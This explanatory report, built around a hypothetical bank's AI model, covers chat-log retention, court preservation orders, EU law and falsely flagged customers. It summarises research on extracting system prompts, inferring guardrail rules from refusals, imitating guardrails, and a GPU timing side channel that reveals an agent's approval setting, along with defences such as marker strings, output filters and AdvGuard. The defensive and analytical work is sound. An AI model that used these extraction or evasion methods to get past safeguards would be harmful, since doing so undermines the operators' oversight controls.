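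In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and access keys in plain text. The entries went back to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings on 29 January. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

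Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake, but its finding doesn't depend on subtle judgement. Its researchers found the database within minutes, according to Fortune (2025). They avoided intrusive queries, and their account doesn't establish whether anyone else had found the database first.

Visitors could also run any operation on the database, so an intruder could have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. If DeepSeek had encrypted the chats and kept the encryption keys elsewhere, the open database would have exposed timestamps and the names of internal services, but not the conversations. A thief could also have used the access keys in the logs to enter other systems. Redacting those keys before writing the log would have prevented that.

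### When a court orders a company to keep its logs

A retention limit works only while the company is legally allowed to delete its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had marked for deletion. OpenAI appealed, but a district judge affirmed the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*).

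According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary business use through the API. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not apply to API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, an order that Wang filed on 9 October 2025 ended the duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. Later in October, OpenAI reported that it still held some data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

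In January 2026, a judge then ruled that OpenAI must give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised chat logs (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and produce only those, but the courts rejected this (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Most of the 20 million conversations therefore probably had nothing to do with the newspapers.

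Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that these chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business and API customers. They all predated the preservation order, so OpenAI was already storing them when the order began. Routinely deleting chats before any dispute would have kept more of them out of court than resisting the order did.

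In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. The bank's logs could become evidence in the same way. If the bank added a rule against bad investment advice in June, a customer who lost money in May might ask for the earlier conversations.

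The bank therefore needs a way to suspend deletion of particular records without suspending it for all records. It should also keep the preserved copies separate from the logs its staff use every day, as OpenAI did.

### European duties to delete, disclose and keep

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, normally within a month. These rules apply to a violation record about Clara. They still apply if the bank pseudonymises the record, as long as it can connect the keyed hash to her account.

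The rules can conflict. If the bank deletes the text of Clara's message after 30 days and she asks for it on day 40, the bank can give her only the time and severity of the violation and the rule involved. The GDPR doesn't require companies to keep data just in case someone asks for it, so the bank would have complied with the law, but Clara would have no evidence of what she wrote.

Giving Clara a complete copy of her record can reveal the safety configuration, because the record includes the pattern and the threshold. A fraudster has the same right of access as anyone else. The GDPR allows a company to protect trade secrets and other people's rights when it answers an access request, but not to refuse all information on those grounds. The bank could give Clara her message and a plain explanation of the rule while leaving out the threshold. Anti-money-laundering law can forbid a bank from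 telling a customer that it has reported her.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. An assistant that answers questions about card payments wouldn't normally count as high-risk. One that assesses whether people can afford a loan would, although the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

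These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the bank has no logging duty under the AI Act yet, while the GDPR has applied since 2018.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act requires a record of events, not the full text of every prompt. Keeping a minimal record for six months and deleting the text much earlier would probably satisfy both laws in most cases. The bank can't rely on a model provider's logs for this record, since the provider may delete them after 30 days and doesn't have to give the bank access.

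### People with a false flag on their record

Suppose Clara is studying for an accountancy exam and asks the assistant how criminals launder money. The guardrail flags the question as possible fraud. She gets a vague refusal, and her account now has a high-severity record. A year later, a loan officer at the bank or another program might treat her more cautiously because of that record, and she would not know why. When real violations are rare, even a good detector routinely makes such mistakes.

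Published figures give only a rough idea of how often people successfully contest such decisions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Account holders who didn't appeal may have known they had broken the rules, or may have found it easier to open another account. The bans also include those for using the service from unsupported countries, so none of these numbers is a false-alarm rate for a guardrail.

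Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the company may keep flagged text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. The score could therefore remain for up to five years after the text is deleted, when nobody can reread the conversation to check it.

Providers generally deal with the company that pays them, not with that company's customers. Microsoft, for example, has typically given its business customers a chance to explain or correct suspicious behaviour unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Here the business customer is the bank, so if Microsoft's system misreads Clara's question, the bank may get to explain it, but Clara depends on the bank to ask her.

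EU law lets her ask the bank to correct inaccurate data. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as refusing her a loan, she can usually also demand that a person review it and can contest the result. These rights are of little use if she doesn't know the record exists.

The bank could mark each record as unreviewed, confirmed or a false alarm, and forbid the use of unreviewed records in decisions about people. If it takes action against someone, it should tell them unless the law prevents this, and keep the relevant text until they have had time to appeal. If it takes no action, it should remove the person's identity from the record when it deletes the text, which leaves the counts intact.

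A correction also has to reach every copy. If a reviewer accepts that Clara was studying for an exam but the fraud team has already imported the flag, the fraud team's copy will still describe her as a possible money launderer. The minimal record makes this easier to prevent, because other systems can store the record's number and look up its current status instead of copying the accusation.

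## How hidden rules become known to outsiders

Clara has no permission to open the bank's guardrail rules, but she could still learn some of them by using the assistant. Apart from diagnostic traces, which go to the programs that call the guardrail, outsiders have three main sources of information: the model's responses, which may reveal its system prompt; its refusals, which show roughly where the limits are; and processing times on shared hardware, which can depend on hidden settings.

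### Why a model can disclose its instructions

A language model receives its rules and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, whereas a bank's database keeps its access rules separate from what a customer types into the search box. The application labels each part of the prompt as system, user or tool text, but those labels are part of the same sequence. The model therefore has to learn in training that system text takes priority over user text when the two conflict.

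*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the priority of a developer's instructions over text from strangers as a goal of training, not a guarantee built into the model. It cites a 2024 study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that models often give both the same priority. Training on examples of conflicting instructions made models more reliable at following the intended priority, but this is only a tendency and may fail when a request differs from the training examples.

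Once a prompt has leaked, a competitor or a thief may be able to look it up instead of extracting it again. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections on GitHub that contain the system prompts of more than 30 AI products. Sometimes a prompt can also be read from the software itself, without getting the model to reveal it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked some of their results against prompts that others had recovered by taking apart the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the bank put its system prompt inside the app on Clara's phone, anyone with the right tools could read it there.

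### What the Nevan audit measured

In an audit called Nevan, Serpa and colleagues tested how many models would reveal a secret. After removing duplicates, they included all 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code through ordinary user messages. Only a response containing the exact code counted as a disclosure.

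The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 346 models it could test, or about 86%, and failed with the other 50. The researchers discarded 17 more that it could not test, for example because they produced only audio.

These figures don't measure the chance that an attack succeeds. A model that disclosed the code after many failed attempts counts the same as one that disclosed it immediately, and the researchers did not use repeated attempts to measure how often each model fails. One disclosure shows that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once, but not that it would do so regularly, that it would produce harmful content, or that another model from the same company has the same weakness. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to disclose a string that the prompt described as a customer's card number.

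A failed attempt does not show that a model is safe. The 50 models that did not disclose the code include many of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The agent tried hard with the most resistant models, and late in the audit about 2,700 conversations produced only one more disclosure. These results suggest that recent models protect their instructions better, but the trend is uneven. GPT-5 did not disclose its code, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did.

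The exact-match test also misses partial and paraphrased disclosures. This matters little for a random code, which is useless if half of it is missing, but it matters more for the bank's rules, because a rule such as "no transfers above $5,000 a day" reveals the same information in any wording.

Zheng and colleagues report an even higher figure, a 100% success rate against 41 commercial models. But they counted an attempt as successful if different approaches produced similar descriptions of the system prompt. That measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model trained to describe itself as helpful and honest might do so whatever its system prompt contained. The team recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines from 68% of the models, and detailed rules from 29%. Only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its system prompt.

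Their tests with known prompts are more convincing. The prompt they recovered from Grok scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to the one its developer had published. In a controlled test, consistency also rose and fell closely with accuracy. So extraction clearly works on some products, although the 100% figure overstates how much it recovers.

### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids the model to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they already knew. They also tried a longer instruction that described known types of attack and how to respond to them. They scored each extraction by converting the recovered text and the real prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating how similar the lists were.

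| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average score by 6.0%, and the detailed instruction reduced it by 18.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the plain instruction than without it.

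These percentages are not shares of the prompt, because two unrelated system prompts would still score well above zero. Both would probably describe a helpful assistant and its duties. If unrelated prompts scored a hypothetical 0.3, the detailed instruction would have removed only about 32% of what the attacker gained ((0.719 − 0.587) / (0.719 − 0.3)).

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports similar results. A plain instruction cut one measure of extraction quality from 13.4 to 2.7 for naive requests, but only from 24.9 to 14.8 for the most effective method. The scores of two weaker methods rose slightly. A plain instruction therefore works mainly against casual requests. It may be worth one sentence in the prompt, as long as the bank doesn't rely on it.

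The wording of a confidentiality instruction also affects how often models disclose protected content. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, collected 46 system prompts that seven models refused to reveal when asked directly. All seven still disclosed protected content in response to some indirect requests. The researchers then had another model rewrite each confidentiality instruction as explicit rules that override any user request. Disclosures became less common but did not stop, and Llama 3 8B improved much less than most of the other models.

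A bank that tests its assistant only with direct requests could wrongly conclude that its prompt is safe. Small changes in wording had large effects, so the bank would also need to repeat its tests whenever it edits the prompt or changes the model.

### Checking responses for leaked text

An output guardrail can compare each response with the system prompt and block any that shares a long run of text with it. The fingerprints used to detect pasted documents would work here too, but they would again miss a paraphrase or a translation.

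Matching shorter passages would catch more leaks but block more legitimate answers. The bank's system prompt may contain the refund policy, which the assistant is supposed to explain to customers. The bank could exclude such passages from the comparison, or leave them out of the system prompt and have the assistant fetch them as public documents.

A planted marker string avoids this kind of false alarm. The developer puts a random string in the system prompt only as a marker, and the guardrail blocks any response that contains it. A string of 16 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so the marker will practically never appear by chance. If each version of the prompt has its own marker, the bank can also identify which version leaked when someone publishes the prompt.

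But a response can reveal a rule without copying the marker next to it, so a missing marker is little evidence that the rules stayed hidden. If the assistant streams its responses and the marker comes at the end of the prompt, the guardrail may also not find the marker until the user has seen the rules. The bank could place several markers in the prompt, or hold back each response until the guardrail has checked it.

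*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes two further defences. One generates a new response when a check detects leaked text, instead of just blocking the old one. The other replaces the written system prompt with a "soft" prompt, a set of numbers that has the same effect on the model but that people can't read. Creating a soft prompt requires access to the model's inner workings, so a bank that rents its model usually couldn't do it.

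*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences against two automated attacks that adapt to the responses they receive. The table gives the range of results across both attacks and four models.

| Defence | How it works | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity of recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
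| Repeated instructions | Surrounds the user's message with protective instructions | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | Removes leaked prompt text from responses | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a less readable equivalent | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | Detects leaks statistically and regenerates the response with a dummy prompt | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious messages before they reach the model | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

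The output filter prevented most exact copies but let through much of the meaning, as expected of a filter that compares text. The other results may not apply to the bank's assistant, because the four models tested (GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) are far less capable than current commercial models. Nayan and colleagues also developed AdvGuard themselves. PromptKeeper protected the prompts about as well as AdvGuard did. AdvGuard's practical advantage is that it examines only the user's messages, so it needs no access to the system prompt, the responses or the model.

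### Linking related messages

AdvGuard was designed for attackers who spread an extraction over many messages, none of which looks suspicious alone. It has three stages.

1. A small classifier gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1. AdvGuard blocks the message at once if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar earlier message in the session. It links the two if their similarity is above a threshold, which the researchers set using 10,000 harmless messages. Linked messages form a group, and the group's score is the sum of its similarities. Links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, give 2.4.
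3. When a group has at least 30 messages and an unusually high score, a small neural network examines how the links are arranged. If it classifies the group as an extraction attempt, AdvGuard refuses the rest of the session.

The neural network is needed because honest work can also produce a high score, as when a customer spends an hour revising a letter of complaint and sends many similar messages. The sum also doesn't show how the messages are linked, since four equal links in a chain have the same total as four links to one central message.

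Nayan and colleagues mixed one attack message with every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The first stage alone caught at least 95% of the attack messages in some collections, but only 69% in a test with longer conversations, where adding the later stages raised the figure to 100%.

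Real attacks are much rarer than one message in ten, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. On three collections of ordinary conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million messages to the bank's assistant were extraction attempts, AdvGuard would catch them all but also flag between about 13,000 and 34,000 harmless messages. At least 93% of its alerts would be false, and some of those false alerts would end an honest customer's session.

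The bank could reduce the harm by sending flagged customers to a human agent instead of refusing them. It could also use the alerts only to apply stricter output checks for the rest of the session.

AdvGuard examines each session separately, so it doesn't cover attackers who spread their messages over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that this would take attackers more effort, but they did not test it. A bank already has some protection because opening an account requires proof of identity, whereas a public chat page without a login has almost none.

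Short attacks are another gap. In Nevan, at least 268 of the 296 models that disclosed their code did so in a conversation with only one user message. AdvGuard's later stages could have helped there only if earlier failed attempts belonged to the same session. In addition, 166 of those disclosures involved a language other than English, while Nayan and colleagues tested only English messages.

### Inferring rules from refusals

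An assistant can keep its system prompt secret and still reveal its rules by following them. If a bank refuses a customer's $8,000 transfer but accepts one for $4,000, the customer can infer that there is probably a limit between the two amounts. No filter can hide this while the bank enforces the limit.

Researchers use the same kind of evidence to hold AI companies to account. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks how companies' models handle social issues by recording refusals, error codes and the reasons some models give. A refusal does not always mean that the topic is forbidden. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, and in 103 of those cases the stated reason was the length of the text.

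Automated methods can go further. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) spent less than $85 in fees to train a small open model to imitate how ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 respond to harmful requests. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, which sounds as if they recovered nearly all the rules.

But they measured this rate with multiple-choice questions on ethics and didn't have the real rules to compare against. Two guardrails can both classify fraud as wrong and still refuse different questions about it. The systems' behaviour also comes partly from how the companies trained the main models, so the imitation may have learned the effects of that training rather than the rules of a separate guardrail.

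The imitations also blocked less than the originals. Yao and colleagues had three other models score how harmful the responses were, for three systems and two sets of prompts. The imitations' responses were more harmful in 15 of these 18 comparisons. On one set of prompts, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and its imitation scored 0.201. An attacker who tested requests on the imitation would therefore find many that it allowed but ChatGPT blocked.

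An imitation of the bank's guardrail might predict that the guardrail refuses obvious fraud, but it would be much less likely to reproduce the fraud filter's exact threshold. It couldn't learn that "Project Heron" is on the word list unless a training message included that name.

### Giving away less in a refusal

A uniform refusal, such as "I can't help with that", shows that the request was blocked but not which rule blocked it. Older models often refused this way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Newer models tend to vary their refusals and give reasons, which helps honest users but also anyone trying to work out the rules.

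A refusal can reveal information through its timing and format as well as its wording. If the input guardrail blocks a message in a tenth of a second and the model takes three seconds to refuse one, a user can tell from the delay which of them acted. The *Longitudinal Monitoring* study found differences in format, with DeepSeek sometimes apologising in English but returning an error code in Chinese. A bank that wants uniform refusals would have to standardise their wording, delay and format.

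Uniform refusals leave honest customers without an explanation. Clara can make a phone call if she learns that transfers above $5,000 need one, but if she learns only that the assistant can't help, she may try again, give up or complain. The bank could explain its refusals when the rule is harmless to reveal or already public, and use a uniform message for suspected fraud. But a thief could then infer from the vague message that the fraud filter had fired.

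Yao and colleagues suggest that companies monitor users for patterns of probing, withhold or obscure responses to suspicious requests, and change their policies over time. They tested none of these measures. Monitoring could slow an attacker who needs thousands of responses, but it could also flag a customer who rewords a refused question three times. A bank could flag users only after dozens of refusals, which few honest customers would reach.

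Changing the policy often would make an imitation outdated, but customers would get different answers to the same question on different days. The bank would also find it harder to explain a past refusal or compare two versions of a rule. It would be more sensible to change the policy only when there is another reason to, and treat any confusion this causes attackers as a bonus.

### Timing on shared hardware

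An outsider may learn about a hidden prompt without receiving any response. McDonald and Bar Or studied packet sizes, and they also list several timing differences that reveal something about a prompt. One comes from caching, where a provider saves work by storing its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another request begins the same way. The second request then finishes sooner, which suggests that someone else recently used the same text.

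*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier attack called Early Bird, in which one user of a service recovered parts of confidential system prompts from differences in response time caused by a shared cache. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this, but the provider would have to repeat more calculations.

Fu and colleagues' own attack requires neither a shared cache nor any contact with the assistant. It targets an agent's approval setting, which determines whether the agent asks a person before taking a consequential action. An attacker who wants to plant instructions in a document might prefer an agent that acts without asking.

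The researchers ran a Qwen3 "mixture of experts" model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Which experts it uses depends partly on the preceding text, including the system prompt. The test software ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the approval setting slightly changed how long the graphics processor took. A second program on the same processor repeatedly timed a small calculation of its own and could detect when the agent's work delayed it.

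The program only had to decide which of two known settings was active. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two settings, was 94.17% (226 correct answers out of 240), compared with 50% for guessing. Across a wider set of tasks, it was right 88.82% of the time even when both settings led the agent to the same decision, so the agent's visible behaviour would not have revealed the setting.

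The attack depends on demanding assumptions. The attacker must:

- run a program on the same graphics processor as the agent, or in the same partition of it
- know which model the agent uses and have both versions of the approval rule
- know each task exactly, and the order and grouping of the requests
- measure both settings on that processor beforehand
- have no other customer's work interfering with the measurements

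The attack recovers only a single yes-or-no fact, not the text of the system prompt. Fu and colleagues varied how often the program took measurements and found that the attack also slows the agent severely.

| Pause between measurements | Accuracy | Median time for the agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | – | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.75% | 7.5 seconds |
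| None | 95.83% | 11.8 seconds |

An accurate attack made the agent about three times slower, which the bank's ordinary performance monitoring should detect. A less intrusive attack was not much more accurate than guessing.

A bank that rents a model from a large provider is probably at little risk from this attack, because the provider's customers can't normally run their own programs on the processors that serve the model. The risk is greater for an organisation that runs its own model on hardware it shares with other users. It can insist on a separate processor or partition, since a program in a neighbouring partition detected nothing in these tests. Software that runs the chosen experts together in a fixed sequence might also hide the difference. The researchers found the same pattern of work at every step in one such program, but they did not run the full attack against it.

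### Applying the rule outside the model

Fu and colleagues also tested a remedy that removes the secret from the model. The model received identical text under both settings, so its calculations no longer depended on the setting. After it proposed an action, a separate trusted program, the broker, applied the approval rule and decided whether the action could go ahead or needed a person's consent.

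Without the broker, the attack was right 95.83% of the time in this smaller test of 48 cases. With the broker, it gave an answer in only 38 cases and was right in 18 of them, which is no better than guessing. The agent's final decisions were correct in all 48 cases with either design, so the added secrecy did not reduce its accuracy. The test covered only one type of attack on the model's processor and did not check whether the broker's own timing or the agent's later actions would reveal the setting.

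The same change protects a rule from extraction, since the model can't disclose text it never received. Serpa and colleagues, like OWASP, recommend leaving secrets out of the system prompt and using deterministic checks for consequential actions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) goes further and advises developers to store system instructions as protected configuration instead of putting them in prompts. This can't work for every instruction, because a model can't answer politely or explain refunds in plain language as instructed unless it receives the instruction. The paper also suggests cryptographic checks on the instructions, but these would mainly detect changes and would not stop a model from repeating them.

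The bank can easily move a rule out of the model if another program has all the facts needed to apply it. The payment system can enforce the transfer limit, and the access keys for the bank's tools can stay in the programs that call those tools.

Rules that depend on the purpose of an action are harder to move. In Fu and colleagues' test, the broker received reliable information about what kind of action the model was proposing and whether the user had authorised it. A real agent's broker would often have to work this out itself. In one incident they mention, an agent's software allowed uploads only to approved websites but did not check whose account would receive the files, so private files went to an attacker's account on an approved site.

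## Whether keeping the rules secret improves safety

A bank that moves its transfer limit from the system prompt into the payment system no longer needs the model to keep the limit secret, but it still has to decide how much to tell customers, researchers and auditors about the limit and the guardrail's other rules. Hiding a rule can slow attackers, but it also keeps honest people from finding the rule's mistakes. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century that a protection should be secure even if attackers know how it works.

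### What an attacker saves by knowing a rule

Suppose the bank's fraud filter holds any transfer above a certain amount until an employee has reviewed it. A thief who knows the amount stays below it from the start, while one who doesn't has to find it by trial, which takes few attempts. If the threshold is a multiple of $10 below $10,000, it has about 1,000 possible values. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it, so about ten attempts are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

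Roughly half of those attempts will exceed the threshold and trigger a review. If each review has a 30% chance of closing his account (an invented figure), the thief loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 accounts on average, since he can use what he learned from a closed account on the next one. He can then sell the threshold to other thieves, who lose no accounts finding it. If the bank never closed accounts after suspicious attempts, he would lose only time finding the threshold. Keeping a threshold secret therefore achieves little unless the bank also monitors failed attempts.

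A thief could also use the configuration to choose a target. If he learns that one bank's guardrail skips attached documents and another's checks them, he can attack the first bank without testing either guardrail.

Exceptions are much harder to find by trial and error. If the bank's test accounts skip the card check, an outsider could question the assistant for months without learning this, but anyone who opens the configuration can read it in a minute. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real example. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August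 2026 risk report.

Announcing the gap while it was open would have shown potential attackers where to look for access. But any of the 50,000 users could have noticed that the model answered questions it normally refused, so secrecy was a weak protection. Secrecy also prevented outside experts from objecting for eleven months.

### Kerckhoffs and open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should be secret, and its users should be able to change it at will. An army can hardly hide a method that thousands of clerks have learned, but it can issue a new key after the enemy captures a clerk.

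In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the same idea to computers and called it "open design". They argued that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can judge for themselves whether it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. This applies to chatbots, whose users can often extract the system prompt or infer rules from refusals.

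The same paper discusses the "work factor", the effort needed to get around a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. For a short password, this is the number of possible guesses. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many mechanisms allow no such calculation, because attackers defeat them by finding a mistake rather than by trying every possibility. A guardrail is vulnerable to both methods. The bank can estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to work out its fraud threshold, but not how long a flaw in one of its patterns will go unnoticed.

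### Why a content filter differs from a cipher

In a good cipher, only the key has to be secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who has read the cipher's full design still has to find the right one. If the key leaks, its owner can generate another in less than a second without changing anything else.

A guardrail's threshold is a poor substitute for a secret key because it has few usable values and is hard to change. Suppose the bank finds that a setting below 0.75 interrupts too many customers and one above 0.85 misses too many secrets. In steps of 0.01, that leaves 11 usable settings, or about 3.5 bits of secrecy (log₂ 11). Changing the setting also changes the error rates. In the earlier example of a million prompts, moving from the medium threshold to the low one added 29,400 false alarms, so a bank whose threshold leaks may have to keep using it.

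Filters also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A detector with a recall of 96.5% misses 35 of every 1,000 secrets, and reading its rules can help an attacker work out which ones. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default explains why such mistakes last. A mechanism that lists what it permits tends to fail by refusing something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas one that lists what it forbids tends to fail by letting something through, which may go unnoticed. Most content filters work in the second way, so someone who reads the word list can look for what is missing from it.

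Honest reviewers can use published rules to find mistakes before attackers do. Mishra's scanner missed many keys that ended in a hyphen, which a careful reader could have predicted from its patterns. Whether publication helps depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the owner can fix it. A programmer may be able to correct a pattern in an afternoon. Errors in a trained classifier are harder to fix, because retraining it to catch one kind of message may make it miss another.

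The bank can add random checks to its filter, which work somewhat like a key. It could announce that employees review every transfer above the threshold and a random 5% of the rest. If a thief splits his money into 20 small transfers, there is then a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance that an employee reviews at least one of them, even if he knows the rule. The bank has to hide only the random selection, which is new each time. These checks add work and delay. With 100,000 small transfers a day, employees would have to review 5,000, nearly all of them legitimate.

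### The $5,000 limit and OWASP's two warnings

OWASP advises that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, but it also warns about prompts that reveal the $5,000 transfer limit. These two positions seem to conflict. OWASP resolves most of the conflict by attributing the danger to the application's design. The disclosure does harm only because the developer left a decision to the model or put something in the prompt that didn't belong there. The table shows how this applies to OWASP's main examples.

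| Text in the system prompt | If only the model applies it | If other software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers are limited to $5,000 a day | A thief knows which rule to talk the model out of | The payment system refuses a larger transfer anyway |
| Refuse requests for information about other users | A reader learns that the model may be able to open other people's files | The search never fetches those files |
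| Administrators may change user records | An attacker tells the model that he is an administrator | The login system checks his role |
| A password for the customer database | Anyone who reads it may be able to open the database | No other check helps if the database accepts the password |

The bank can print the $5,000 limit in its brochure once the payment system enforces it. Until then, hiding the limit may delay misuse, but the bank should use that time to move the rule into the payment system. Disclosing the password, however, is harmful in itself, so the bank has to remove it from the prompt and change it.

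A simple program can't enforce every rule. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt, then uses a planted instruction to get around the bans and run code on the company's system. Ordinary software could have removed links and disabled code execution, whatever the attacker knew, but deciding what is offensive takes judgement. OWASP recommends leaving that decision to a system outside the model, usually a classifier with its own threshold. This makes the rule harder to override with instructions, but an attacker who knows the threshold can still write text that scores just below it. OWASP's position on system prompts therefore doesn't settle whether a bank should publish its guardrail settings.

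### Measuring what the knowledge is worth

None of the extraction and imitation experiments described earlier isolates the effect of knowing the configuration. Serpa, Zheng, Nayan and their colleagues measured how well attackers could recover hidden text, but not whether having that text helped them get more past the safeguards. Yao and colleagues had no real rules to compare with their imitation.

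The bank could measure the effect itself. It would divide its security testers into two groups at random and give both the same guardrail, the same goals and the same number of attempts, but show the configuration to only one group. Suppose the uninformed testers succeed in 10% of attempts and the informed ones in 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group would need about

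n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 attempts

The real number would be higher because attempts by the same tester tend to be similar. The bank should also record how many attempts each tester needs before the first success, since secrecy may delay attackers without stopping them.

If testers who knew the rules and testers who didn't were equally good at getting past the guardrail, the bank would have little reason to hide the rules. If the informed testers did much better, the bank would know that its guardrail depends on secrecy, and it would have a list of the weaknesses they had found. Fixing those weaknesses would protect the bank better than hiding the configuration more carefully, because a former employee may remember the rules.

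### What secrecy costs honest people

Customers can't follow a rule they don't know about. If the guardrail flags Clara's exam question about money laundering, she can't point out that the rule should have an exception for students, because she doesn't know what the rule is. A bank that never explains its rules may also treat customers inconsistently without anyone outside noticing.

Researchers who want to check a secret guardrail have to behave much like attackers. A researcher who sends 500 variations of a refused question to measure false alarms looks the same to a monitoring system as an attacker searching for a way past the guardrail, and may lose their account. The result is still only an estimate, because the researcher often can't tell whether a refusal came from the guardrail or from the model's own training.

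Keeping the rules secret also has disadvantages for the bank. Mistakes are likely to last longer if only the few people who wrote the rules read them. The bank can also more easily put off fixing a weakness, because customers and journalists can't ask about one they have never heard of.

### What developers publish and withhold

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, so anyone can read them without extracting them and compare versions. The published prompts don't include those that business customers write, so the bank would have to decide whether to publish its own.

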